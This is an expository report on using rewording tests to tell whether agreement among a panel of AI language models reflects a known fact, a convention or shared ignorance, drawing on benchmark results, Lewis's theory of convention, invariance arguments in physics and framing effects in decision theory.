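# Rewording tests for telling factual from conventional agreement among AI models

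## Model agreement as evidence, and questions of fact and convention

A rewording test is a check on agreement among AI models. An investigator asks several models the same question separately and notes the answer most of them give. The investigator then asks again with the question reworded or the options reordered, and looks at whether the models still agree, and on what. The test addresses a weakness in the common practice of treating agreement among models as a sign that their answer is correct. Models may agree because each has arrived at a fact, or because they all picked up the same custom or mistake from similar training data.

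The models in this report are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. A *panel* is a set of models that answer the same question separately. The panel's *consensus* is the answer that most of its members give, together with the share that gives it, for example "seven, from nine models out of ten".

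People consult panels of models when they cannot check an answer themselves. Someone who asks a model about a drug interaction or the meaning of a contract clause usually has no answer key, and an expert's time may cost more than the answer is worth. Asking the same model again helps only a little, because a model with a misconception tends to repeat it. A model from another developer may make different mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures disagreement using only two models. One model writes an answer, and the second reads the question and answer in a single pass and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. The measure, cross-model perplexity, is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If the second model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2; if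 it gives every token 0.1, the perplexity is 10. A high value means that the models disagree, and it can be computed without knowing the correct answer.

### Many ways to be wrong

Suppose two clerks separately add up the same long column of figures and both get 48,317. The total is very probably correct, even if neither clerk is especially careful. Agreement favors the correct answer because a mistake could produce any of thousands of wrong totals, so two clerks who both made mistakes would rarely get the same one, while two correct additions always match.

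Suppose three models answer a multiple-choice question with four options, one of them correct, and each model picks the correct option with probability 0.7 and each wrong option with probability 0.1. Assume also that the models err independently, meaning that one model's mistake makes another's no more likely. All three then pick the correct option with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. They all pick a particular wrong option with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so they agree on any of the three wrong options with probability 0.003. Of every 346 unanimous answers, 343 are therefore correct, or about 99%, compared with 70% of a single model's answers.

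A majority is weaker evidence than unanimity. At least two of the three models pick the correct option with probability 0.784, and at least two pick the same wrong option with probability 0.084, so a majority answer is right about 90% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how errors are spread across the wrong answers. If every error falls on the same tempting option, the three models agree on it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, and a unanimous answer is right in 343 cases out of 370, about 93%. Yes-or-no questions always work like this because they have only one wrong answer. Questions with an open-ended numerical answer are closer to the clerks' column of figures, so agreement on them is better evidence.

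Even the 93% figure depends on the models usually being right. On a trick question, where each model picks the correct option with probability 0.3 and the tempting one with probability 0.7, a unanimous answer is wrong 93% of the time. Unanimous answers are wrong more often in a larger panel, nearly 99% of the time with five such models.

Real models do not err independently either. They learn from overlapping text, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the rest. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, represents this by giving each question its own difficulty, so that all the models do well on some questions and badly on others. Let *a* be the models' average accuracy and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together, and let *k* = 1/ρ − 1. The probability that three models all err on a question is then

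(1 − *a*) × [(1 − *a*)*k* + 1]/(*k* + 1) × [(1 − *a*)*k* + 2]/(*k* + 2).

With *a* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, close to the correlation that Liu measured between models from different developers, the probability that all three models are wrong is about 0.15, compared with 0.027 for independent models. The probability that all three are right also rises, from 0.343 to about 0.54. If errors still spread evenly over three wrong options, a unanimous answer is right about 97% of the time, a small loss. If they all go to one tempting option, the figure drops to 78%. Adding two more such models would raise that 78% only to 81%, whereas with independent errors it would raise 93% to nearly 99%. Correlation is damaging when the models' errors also fall on the same wrong answer. A *shared error* here is the same wrong answer from several models, usually for a common reason such as similar training data.

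### How well agreement picks out correct answers

Liu also tested whether agreement works in practice. The main panel had four models from four developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model attempted every problem once, with the same instructions and without seeing the others' work. The problems came from seven public benchmarks, which included school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics, graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broad knowledge test with ten options per question (MMLU-Pro).

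In one experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem, and Liu compared ways of choosing among them. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), choosing the most frequent answer was correct on 36.7% of the problems, and having Qwen3-235B score its own candidates was correct on 30.0%. Choosing the candidate whose answer matched the answers of most of the other three models was correct on 56.7%, the highest score possible, because none of the twelve candidates was correct on the remaining problems. The examination has only 30 problems, so the gain over the most frequent answer is six problems. OlympiadBench, with 674 problems, provides more reliable evidence. Using the other models' answers raised accuracy there from 65.4% to 72.6%, out of a possible 79.1%. On GPQA the improvement was 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

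The panel also raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 63.3% to 83.3% when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates, so the gains did not come from Qwen3-235B's particular weaknesses. The panel also did better than repeated attempts by one model. The most common answer among 32 attempts by Qwen3-235B was right on 43.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, while the four-model panel, with one attempt per model, got 70.0%. Liu also compared the panel with four verifiers, which are models trained specifically to score solutions. On the 500 competition problems of MATH-500, the panel scored 96.6%, about the same as the best verifier's 95.6%, although the verifiers read the full reasoning and the panel used only final answers.

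The results that bear most directly on agreement as evidence come from the questions on which all four models gave the same answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Panel right, all questions | Panel unanimous | Panel right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |
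| AIME 2025 | 30 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% |
| GPQA | 198 | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

On every benchmark, unanimous answers were correct more often than the panel's answers overall. The two perfect scores rest on only ten and six problems, so they are weaker evidence than the 99.5% on MATH-500. The pattern also held for computer programs, where Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they produced identical outputs on the same inputs. Programs passed the held-out tests 95.2% of the time when all four models' programs agreed, compared with 52.9% when they split.

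On MMLU-Pro, the panel agreed on a wrong answer to 143 of the 1,000 questions. Liu attributes this to the multiple-choice format, which makes wrong answers coincide more often than a free-form format does. But the format cannot be the whole explanation. The models must also have favored the same wrong options, because four models that spread their errors evenly over nine wrong options would all pick the same one on only about 1 in 700 questions, even if they got every question wrong.

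Liu read the six GPQA questions on which the panel was unanimous and marked wrong. Two were grading errors, since the agreed answer matched the key in a slightly different form. Correcting them would raise the unanimous score from 20 out of 26 to 22. In three others, the models had made the same substantive mistake, such as leaving the same details out of the description of a molecule. The sixth concerned an enthalpy of formation, the heat involved in forming a compound from its elements. All four models gave 1900 kilojoules per mole, and the answer key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, the same quantity on a different basis. The models had the chemistry right but reported the figure per mole, as is customary in textbooks, while the writer of the key followed a different convention.

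### What makes something a convention

As the chemistry question shows, the arithmetic assumes that a right answer exists, since 0.7 stood for the probability that a model gives it. Suppose three models each answer "seven" with probability 0.95 when asked how many continents there are, because most of the text they learned from counts seven. They will all answer seven about 86% of the time. Their agreement is good evidence of how English-speaking writers count continents, but it provides very little information about the Earth.

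The best-known account of such customs is in the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their choices and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner and do not care whether they eat at Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they choose different ones, so each diner's best choice depends on where the other will go.

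A convention, for Lewis, is a settled way of solving a problem of this kind when it keeps coming up. In the main version of the definition, a regularity *R* in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if and only if:

1. all the members follow *R*;
2. each member expects the others to follow it;
3. the members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
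4. when all of them, or all but one, follow *R*, each member wants the whole population to follow it;
5. there is a rival regularity *R′*, which nobody could follow at the same time as *R*, and each member would want the whole population to follow *R′* if all of them, or all but one, did so.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Clause 5 matters most for sorting questions because it requires an alternative that would have served as well. Driving on the right meets this requirement, since people could have settled on driving on the left. People everywhere also eat and sleep, but nobody calls that a convention because they had no alternative to settle on.

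Philosophers have argued over nearly every part of this definition, including clause 5. Seumas Miller tested it on the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag, while a hunter who hunts hares gets 1 whatever the other does. A hare hunter gains nothing if the other also hunts hares, so hunting hares cannot be a convention on Lewis's definition. Hunting stag then has no conventional alternative, yet Miller thinks it could plainly be a convention. Tyler Burge accepted that a convention must have an alternative but denied that people must know of it. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that they still speak it by convention. This matters for panels of models because it suggests that a convention can be followed without being recognized as one. A person or a model can give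 a customary answer as flatly as a factual one, so a confident tone does not show which kind of answer it is.

Philosophers also disagree about whether conventions come in degrees. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman hold that a solution can be more or less arbitrary, depending on how likely it was to arise and how likely it is to last. Cailin O'Connor proposes measuring arbitrariness by how likely a solution was to arise, and concludes that "almost everything is at least a little conventional". On this view, the line between fact and convention is blurred, and some questions will fall near it.

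A convention can involve just one person. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) extends Lewis's account to individuals, arguing that they also face coordination problems with arbitrary solutions. It cites Otto Neurath's earlier argument that, in language, a person's earlier and later selves are related in the same way as two people. Someone who defines a symbol on page one and uses it the same way on page two hundred is doing something like this.

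A panel of models fits Lewis's definition poorly because its members answer separately and gain nothing by matching. When they give the same customary answer, they are reproducing a convention that human writers keep up for their own reasons. But the alternative in clause 5 does carry over to the questions the models are asked. A *factual question* has a correct answer that does not depend on which standard or custom the answerer adopts. A *convention-bound question* has no single correct answer until someone chooses a standard or custom, and another choice would have served as well.

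### Sorting some hard cases

"Which side of the road do people drive on in Britain?" is a factual question about a convention. The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, part of Britain's official guidance for road users, instructs drivers to keep to the left unless signs or markings indicate otherwise, and a visitor from France who prefers the right must still answer "left". Conventions create facts, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers consider these full-fledged facts, like the fact of who owns a particular house. When Sweden moved its traffic from left to right at five in the morning on 3 September 1967, the correct answer for Sweden changed, but there was one correct answer both before and after. By contrast, "Which side should a new country choose?" is largely a question of convention. About 165 countries and territories drive on the right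 and 75 on the left, and both arrangements work, although a country with neighbors may have good reason to copy them.

The question "How many continents are there?" is convention-bound. Schools in most English-speaking countries teach seven. Schools in Greece and much of Latin America teach six, counting the Americas as one, and Russian schools mostly teach a different six, with Europe and Asia joined as Eurasia. Counting each unbroken landmass as one continent gives four: Afro-Eurasia, America, Antarctica and Australia. People who give these answers agree about where the land and water are but disagree about what to call a continent, so no survey of the Earth would settle the question. The shape of the land still limits the choice, and no one counts forty, so it seems apt to treat being convention-bound as a matter of degree here.

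Whether zero is a natural number is a clear example of a mathematical question whose answer depends on convention. The mathematics part of *Quantities and units* (2019), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard, defines the natural numbers as the positive integers and zero. A set of UC Davis lecture notes defines them as the positive integers alone. The number theory textbook that contains Gordon College's *Prologue* starts them at zero, but warns that authors disagree and that number theorists tend to leave zero out. MathWorld's *Natural Number* reports no general agreement, and quotes one mathematician who allows zero into a set of natural numbers "whenever convenient". Both sides accept that zero plus five is five. They differ only over whether the term "natural number" covers zero, and either usage works.

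Naming the standard turns questions like these into factual ones. The answer to "Does the set of natural numbers include zero in ISO 80000-2?" is yes, and anyone can look it up. The answer to "How many continents do Greek schools teach?" is six. The chemistry question in Liu's set would have had one correct answer if it had asked for kilojoules per gram. Adding the standard changes the question to one about a document or a curriculum, which a model can get wrong simply because it lacks the information. This is why naming the standard can also serve as a test when it is unclear what a panel's agreement is based on.

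The request *Write a metaphor about time* is not missing a standard. It has many good answers, and someone who asks ten writers would be disappointed to get the same one ten times. If a panel converges, as language models tend to on this request, the many-ways-to-be-wrong argument does not explain the agreement, because different answers would not have been errors. More likely, one answer stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and the most common reply was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Schelling called such options *focal points*, meaning options that people choosing separately settle on because they stand out, not because they are correct. Models asked for a metaphor are not trying to match someone else's choice, as Schelling's students were, but an image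 that is prominent in all their training data can have the same effect.

A question can be factual even if nobody can answer it. Once we define what counts as a fish and where the North Sea ends, whether the number of fish in it was even or odd at noon yesterday does not depend on convention. Nobody knows the answer, and a panel of models that agreed on "even" would not know it either. Models can appear to be guessing either because they don't know the answer or because the question has no single correct answer.

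### Frames and reformulations

The sorting above required some knowledge of roads, continents and number theory. An investigator with thousands of questions, many on unfamiliar subjects, would like a method that uses only the models' answers. Rewording the questions is one candidate.

A *frame* is one wording, ordering or presentation of a question. "Is 91 a prime number?" and "Is 91 a composite number?" are two frames for the same question. (A composite number is a whole number above 1 that is not prime; 91 is composite because it equals 7 × 13.) A *reformulation* is a change of frame meant to leave the correct answer unchanged once answers are on a common scale. The common scale is necessary because the correct reply is "no" to the first wording and "yes" to the second, though both mean "composite". An investigator who compared only the bare words would wrongly conclude that a model giving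 both replies had changed its answer.

Suppose five models answer both versions. If all five answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, they agree in both frames that 91 is composite. This is *invariance*, which means staying the same under a stated set of reformulations. The models' answer about 91 might stay the same when "composite" replaces "prime" but change when the question is in French. If all five answer "no" to both versions, they have agreed on "composite" in one frame and "prime" in the other, which is a *reversed consensus*. If they all answer "no" to the first version but split three to two on the second, the result is a *lost consensus*, meaning they agree in one frame but not the other.

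The consensus in this example may have reversed because the five models lean toward the word "no", whatever the question. A *response-format effect* is a shift caused by the answer word, the label or the printed position of an option, rather than by the content of the question. Whether 91 is prime is a factual question, so a reversal here could not show that the answer depends on convention.

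## The argument from invariance to fact or convention

The rewording test draws on an old idea that what is objectively real stays the same from every point of view. A coin looks round from above and oval at an angle, but people who walk around it agree on its shape. Similarly, an answer that survives every rewording seems to reflect a fact, while one that changes with the wording seems to reflect a convention. Philosophers of physics have developed this idea in detail, and most of the difficulties they found also arise for panels of AI models.

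### Invariance as a mark of objectivity

The philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of objectivity on this idea in *Invariances* (2001). He began with three marks of an objective fact. People can get at it in different ways, for instance by sight and by touch; they can agree about it; and it holds whatever anyone believes, wants or measures. He thought a single feature explained all three marks, and he defined an objective fact as one that is "invariant under all admissible transformations" (quoted in Reutlinger's *Objectivity as Independence*, 2021). A transformation is a systematic change, such as turning an object around or switching to another scale of measurement. A bottle keeps its shape when someone turns it, so its shape is objective.

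Temperature scales show how the definition separates facts from conventions. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The third reading is twice the second in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so the doubling comes from the scale. But the gap between the second and third readings is twice the gap between the first and second on both scales (20 against 10, and 36 against 18), so that comparison is a fact about the temperatures.

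Nozick's main example comes from Einstein's special theory of relativity. Observers who move at a constant velocity relative to one another measure different times and distances between the same two events. The Lorentz transformations, which convert one observer's measurements into another's, leave one combination of time and distance unchanged. *Against All Likelihood* (2026), a recent work that takes up Nozick's definition, gives this space-time interval as

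ds² = c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz²,

where dt is the time between the events, dx, dy and dz are the distances between them in three directions, and c is the speed of light. Suppose that one observer measures 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds between two flashes. (A light-second is the distance that light travels in one second, so in these units c is 1.) The squared interval is 25 − 9 = 16. An observer who travels from the first flash to the second, at 60% of the speed of light, measures 4 seconds and no distance, which also gives 16. Another who moves at the same speed in the opposite direction measures 8.5 seconds and 7.5 light-seconds, and 72.25 − 56.25 is again 16. The three disagree about time and about distance but agree about the interval.

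The philosopher Colin McGinn, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, was not persuaded. He argued that time and distance depend on the observer's motion but are not private or dependent on anyone's mind, and that they pass Nozick's own three tests. McGinn also pointed out that other transformations would give other "objective" facts. Moving a bottle changes its position but not its shape, and denting it can change its shape without changing its position, but this doesn't make shape more objective than position.

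McGinn did accept the temperature example. Nothing in nature makes 32 the right number for the freezing point of water, because people chose the scale. But the changing numbers are a sign of convention only because we already know that the two scales are rival human choices. An investigator who sees a panel change its answer usually does not know this about the two wordings.

### Symmetry and convention in physics

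Debs and Redhead (2007) argue in *Objectivity, invariance, and convention* that physics may represent the world objectively even though it depends on conventional choices. They therefore reject the view that finding a convention in a theory counts against its objectivity.

Physicists work with an idealized model of part of the world, such as a set of events in space and time, and represent it mathematically, for example with coordinates. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the model's structure unchanged. When a model has symmetries, several mathematical representations fit it equally well, and physicists have to pick one. In special relativity, the options include inertial frames, the viewpoints of observers who are not accelerating. A physicist who describes a collision from the laboratory's frame could have used a passing spaceship's frame instead, much as Lewis's drivers could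 have settled on the other side of the road. The spacetime interval between two events is the same in both frames.

Sebastian Lutz and Stephan Hartmann reconstruct the argument from symmetry to objectivity in their contribution to Nounou, Dorato and colleagues' *A new perspective on objectivity and conventionalism* (2010), a symposium on Debs and Redhead's book. The argument starts from the intuition that objective facts are the same from any perspective. In physics, taking up a perspective means choosing a representation, so a fact that appears the same in every representation is objective. A model's symmetries turn one representation into another, so any feature of the model that they all leave unchanged is objective. Debs and Redhead do not think that every objective feature is invariant, because the identity of an individual object might be objective without being invariant. They therefore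 limit the claim that objectivity and invariance imply each other to relations, such as the interval between two events.

Simultaneity is harder to classify than the interval. Suppose a light signal leaves Earth at noon, bounces off a distant mirror and returns ten seconds later. Einstein's rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conventionality of Simultaneity* (1998) explains, says the signal reached the mirror at the midpoint, five seconds past noon. This assumes that light travels equally fast in both directions, which nobody can check without synchronized clocks at both ends, and synchronizing them is the original problem. The philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Adolf Grünbaum therefore held that any moment between departure and return could be chosen as the time of reflection. If the signal departs at time t₁ and returns at t₂, it reaches the mirror at t₁ + ε(t₂ − t₁), where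 ε may be any number between 0 and 1. Einstein chose ε = 1/2. With ε = 0.3, the light takes three seconds to get there and seven to come back, and all the observations stay the same.

### Who chooses the transformations?

Lutz and Hartmann's most serious objection to the argument from symmetry concerns the source of the idealized model. The model determines which transformations count as symmetries, so one can make a feature invariant simply by writing it into the model. For example, a model of four people at a round table might record only who sits next to whom. Rotating everyone by one seat then preserves the model's structure, so "sits in the north seat" is not invariant. If the model also records which seat is the north one, the rotation no longer preserves the structure, and "sits in the north seat" becomes invariant, even though the actual seating is the same.

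Lutz and Hartmann conclude that a feature is objective only relative to a set of transformations. That leaves the question of whether the world itself singles out one model, and so one set. In 1952, the mathematician Hermann Weyl equated objectivity with invariance under the transformations that preserve a structure, but admitted that reality may not clearly show which transformations these are. *Reflections on the four facets of symmetry* (2011) reproduces the passage.

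The debate over simultaneity turned on this question. Malament (1977), in *Causal Theories of Time and the Conventionality of Simultaneity*, addressed Grünbaum's claim that simultaneity is "conventional rather than factual". Malament proved that Einstein's rule is the only nontrivial simultaneity relation that can be defined from an observer's unaccelerated path and the facts about which events could causally influence each other. Some philosophers thought this showed that simultaneity is factual. Sarkar and Stachel (1999), in *Did Malament Prove the Non-Conventionality of Simultaneity*, replied that the proof requires simultaneity to stay the same when past and future are swapped, and that there is no physical reason to require this. Without that requirement, other rules also qualify, including one that counts events as simultaneous if an observer sees them at the same moment. Robert Rynasiewicz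 objected that Sarkar and Stachel had misunderstood what it takes to define a relation. Domenico Giulini objected to a different transformation, enlarging or shrinking everything, but still found Einstein's rule to be the only one relative to a chosen frame (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Discussion of Malament's Theorem*). These philosophers and physicists agree on what observers would measure, but much of their disagreement is over which transformations must leave a factual relation unchanged.

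The choice of transformation is not always arbitrary. Earman, in *Laws, Symmetry, and Symmetry Breaking; Invariance, Conservation Principles, and Objectivity*, treats symmetry principles as assumptions that physicists can revise in the light of evidence and theory, and gives an example from the seventeenth century. According to Descartes, a moving body pushes a lighter one at rest along with it, but bounces off a heavier one at rest and leaves it where it was. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz were sure that this was wrong, though neither had done the experiments. To someone moving along with the heavy body in the first case, the heavy body is at rest and the light one is approaching, which is the second case. Descartes's rules therefore give two incompatible outcomes for one collision. Physicists had good reasons to use this change of viewpoint as a test, because they had good reasons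 to think that the laws of motion are the same for both observers.

There is no comparably developed theory of which rewordings should make no difference, and an investigator can bias the result by choosing which ones to use. Reutlinger objects that Nozick's definition makes objectivity too easy to achieve. A person's political convictions would stay the same if a grain of sand moved on Mars, but this does not make them objective. Adding "please" to a question is about as trivial, and it would leave almost any consensus unchanged. Reutlinger proposes defining objectivity relative to a stated list of alternatives. Similarly, a panel's answer is invariant only under a stated set of rewordings. Adding a change to the list makes the test stricter, but an answer unchanged by ten trivial changes need not be more stable than one unchanged by a single demanding change.

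The investigator also cannot define an equivalent wording as one that produces the same answer. If an investigator threw out every rewording that changed the panel's answer, the remaining ones would all show perfect stability. Read and Møller-Nielsen's *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries* discusses a similar circularity that the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta found in physics. Physicists use symmetries to work out which features of a theory matter, so they cannot first define symmetries as the transformations that preserve those features. Someone has to judge whether wordings are equivalent from their meaning, without looking at the answers.

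Another problem is that a rewording need not introduce a rival convention. Going from Celsius to Fahrenheit replaces one convention with another, so the conventional part of a reading has to change. Suppose a panel answers "100" when asked, in British spelling, at how many degrees water boils at sea level. Changing the word order will probably leave the answer at 100, because the new wording doesn't suggest another scale. Changing to American spelling might turn it into 212. That could expose the convention, but only by hinting at Fahrenheit, and one could reasonably object that the two wordings are then different questions. A test that uses only clearly equivalent rewordings may therefore fail to detect a convention.

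### Equivalent descriptions in decision theory

Decision theory, the study of how a rational person would choose, has its own principle of invariance. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) defines it as the requirement that different representations of the same choice problem yield the same preference. Two descriptions count as the same problem if the person choosing would, on reflection, consider them equivalent. This avoids the circularity, because one can ask people whether two descriptions are equivalent separately from asking them to choose.

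People often break the rule. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, participants chose between surgery and radiation as treatments for lung cancer. Some read how many of 100 patients would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died. The figures were equivalent, but 18% of the first group chose radiation, compared with 44% of the second. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients. The experimenters concluded that people do not automatically translate descriptions into a common form before choosing, not that the better treatment is a matter of convention. They contrasted this with vision, where a white circle seen from an angle in dim light still looks white and circular.

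Another of their examples has an option that is plainly better. Each of 150 participants made two choices at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

Most took the sure gain in the first pair and the gamble in the second, and 73% made both choices. Together, these choices give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The two options they turned down give a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is better whatever happens. 3% picked that combination. When the experimenters showed the combined options with the outcomes already added up, everyone chose the better one.

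Physicists and decision theorists interpret a failure of invariance differently. Physicists treat a quantity as frame-dependent if its measurement changes from frame to frame, while decision theorists blame the chooser if a preference changes with the description of the options. Either interpretation could apply when rewording a question changes a panel's answer, since the question may depend on a convention or the models may have handled it badly.

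### From a changed consensus to a convention

The tempting inference about panels has four premises.

1. Models that know the only correct answer to a question give it under every equivalent wording.
2. The two wordings are equivalent.
3. The panel's consensus changed from one wording to the other.
4. If models agree without knowing a single correct answer, they are following a convention.

The first three premises imply that the models were not all reporting a single correct answer that they knew. Together with the fourth, they imply that the models' original agreement was conventional. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

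Premise 1 is an idealization, though *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) provides some support for it. When the author reduced choices between risky options to pure mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 worked out that the options had equal value and said every time that they were indifferent, whether the problem concerned gains or losses. But framing influenced the models' choices when the scenarios were in ordinary language. A model that can calculate the answer may not do so when the question does not look like mathematics, just as the people in the gambling experiment could recognize the better combination only after someone had added it up. Premise 1 also assumes that all the models on the panel know the same things. If six models out of ten know the answer and the other four happen to guess it in the first wording, rewording the question can reduce agreement from ten to six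 even though the six that know the answer still give it.

Premise 2 can fail even for a pair of wordings as simple as "they should" and "they should not". In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas in both forms. For example, a model had to agree or disagree that a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment, and separately that it should not. Agreeing with both is incoherent, but someone who thinks an action is allowed but not required can coherently disagree with both. A program that treats disagreement with "should not" as approval would wrongly record this person as changing sides. Only 1 of the 198 hand-coded responses took that position, so it cannot explain much of the instability. Elkins and Chun also note that when readers could understand looser paraphrases in different ways, different answers are not evidence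 of failure. Supposedly equivalent questions can differ in other ways that affect factual questions too.

Premise 3 depends on putting the answers on a common scale and ruling out chance. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so they may answer the same question differently on a second try. Among the models in Elkins and Chun's study, agreement fell from 73% to 59% when "should" became "should not". Before attributing such a drop to wording, an investigator would want to know how much agreement varies when the wording stays the same.

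Premise 4 is false. Suppose a panel answers "yes" when asked whether the number of fish in the North Sea at noon yesterday was even, and "yes" again when asked whether it was odd. The consensus has reversed, but the question is factual. The models lack the information to answer and default to "yes". One could repair the premise by adding lack of information as a second explanation, but the argument would then show only that the panel was following a convention or lacked the information to answer. Someone deciding whether to look for a standard or for better evidence still couldn't tell which to look for.

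The inference from a stable consensus to a known fact also fails. Premise 1 says that knowledge produces stability, which does not imply that stability comes from knowledge. A panel that counts seven continents will probably do so however the question is worded in ordinary English, and models that all learned the same mistake may repeat it just as reliably.

### Three hypotheses and Bayes' rule

A changed consensus can still be evidence, even though it proves neither convention nor ignorance. Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh it. The rule multiplies the probability of each explanation before the test by the probability of the observed result if that explanation is true, and then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Three explanations cover the main possibilities for a question on which the panel agrees in the first wording:

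- *known fact*: the question is factual and the models know the answer;
- *convention*: the question is convention-bound;
- *unknown fact*: the question is factual but the models do not know the answer, whether they are guessing or share a mistake.

A flip is any reversed or lost consensus. The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose the panel agrees on 1,000 questions, of which 600 concern known facts, 200 conventions and 200 unknown facts. Suppose also that a rewording produces a flip with probability 0.05 for a known fact, 0.5 for a convention and 0.6 for an unknown fact. Then 30 of the questions about known facts flip, as do 100 of those about conventions and 120 of those about unknown facts. That makes 250 flips and 750 stable answers.

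| Explanation | Before the test | Flip probability | After a flip | After stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 60% | 0.05 | 12% | 76% |
| Convention | 20% | 0.5 | 40% | 13% |
| Unknown fact | 20% | 0.6 | 48% | 11% |

After a flip, the models probably did not know the answer, and ignorance is slightly more likely than convention, at odds of 6 to 5. The two were equally likely before the flip, and the odds moved little because both explanations make a flip about equally likely. A stable answer is useful but modest evidence of a known fact, raising its probability from 60% to 76%.

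The next table changes one assumption at a time to show which numbers matter. Each cell gives the probabilities of known fact, convention and unknown fact, in that order. Some cells add up to 99% or 101% because of rounding.

| Assumption | After a flip | After stability |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 12%, 40%, 48% | 76%, 13%, 11% |
| Known facts flip with probability 0.2 | 35%, 29%, 35% | 73%, 15%, 12% |
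| Conventions flip with probability 0.1 | 18%, 12%, 71% | 69%, 22%, 10% |
| Unknown facts flip with probability 0.2 | 18%, 59%, 24% | 69%, 12%, 19% |
| Starting probabilities of 95%, 1% and 4% | 62%, 7%, 31% | 98%, 1%, 2% |

The flip probability for known facts strongly affects how to interpret a flip. If a clumsy rewording raises it from 0.05 to 0.2, the chance that the models knew the answer despite the flip roughly triples, from 12% to 35%. The flip probability for known facts hardly matters after a stable result. Even if known facts never flipped, stability would raise the chance that the models knew the answer only to 77%, because some conventions and unknown facts also survive rewording. To make stability more informative, an investigator needs rewordings that flip conventions and unknown facts more often.

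Whether a flip is evidence of convention or of ignorance depends on the ratio between their flip probabilities and on how common each was to begin with. If conventions are so well established in the training data that they flip only one time in ten, a flip is strong evidence of ignorance. If ignorance usually takes the form of a shared mistake that survives rewording, a flip is evidence of convention instead. The last row of the table resembles a set of school arithmetic problems, where the models know nearly every answer. Most flips in such a set come from known facts that the rewording disturbed, so reading them as signs of convention would almost always be wrong.

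Testing several rewordings may help less than it seems. If each rewording were an independent trial, a second stable result would raise the probability of a known fact from 76% to 87%. But a flip probability of 0.5 for conventions could also mean that half of them flip under every rewording and the other half never flip. If known and unknown facts divide in the same way, the first rewording removes everything that can flip, and the second leaves the probability at 76%. Unknown facts probably do divide to some extent. Suppose that 125 of the 200 are guesses that flip 90% of the time, and the other 75 are shared mistakes that flip 10% of the time. The average flip probability is still 0.6, but about 68 of the 80 that stay stable under the first rewording are shared mistakes, and most of those will stay stable under a second.

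### Measuring the probabilities

To replace the illustrative numbers with measured ones, an investigator would need questions of known type. They would keep the questions on which the panel agrees in the first wording and count how many flip in the second. For known facts, the questions need reliable answer keys and some separate sign that the models know the answers, such as correct replies over many open-ended attempts. *FramingQA* (2026) defines the framing effect in a way that suits this measurement, as a change in a model's response while the evidence and the fact it determines stay fixed. About 400 questions would be enough to estimate a flip rate near 5% to within roughly two percentage points.

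Testing with facts that the models don't know takes at least two sets of questions, one for guesses and one for shared mistakes. Guesses are easy to collect by asking about things that no model could have read, such as the result of a coin toss that someone wrote in a private notebook. Shared mistakes have to come from questions with answer keys where the panel agrees on a wrong answer, like the 143 that Liu found in MMLU-Pro. An average over the two sets is useful only if it weights them by how often guesses and shared mistakes occur among the questions of interest.

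The clearest test questions for conventions are those with documented rival standards, such as whether zero is a natural number. Moral dilemmas are a poor substitute, even though researchers have already measured how often models change their answers to them. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) required its dilemmas to be morally ambiguous, as judged by its authors, and left formal validation for later work. Philosophers disagree about whether an ambiguous dilemma has no correct answer or has one that is hard to find. Using flip rates from such dilemmas as the rate for conventions would assume an answer to that dispute.

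The starting probabilities depend on which questions the investigator asks. The investigator can estimate them by having relevant experts sort a random sample of the questions on which the panel agrees. A hospital that asks about drug doses and a publisher that asks about punctuation would get very different proportions, so the same flip should lead them to different conclusions.

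## Designing and scoring the tests

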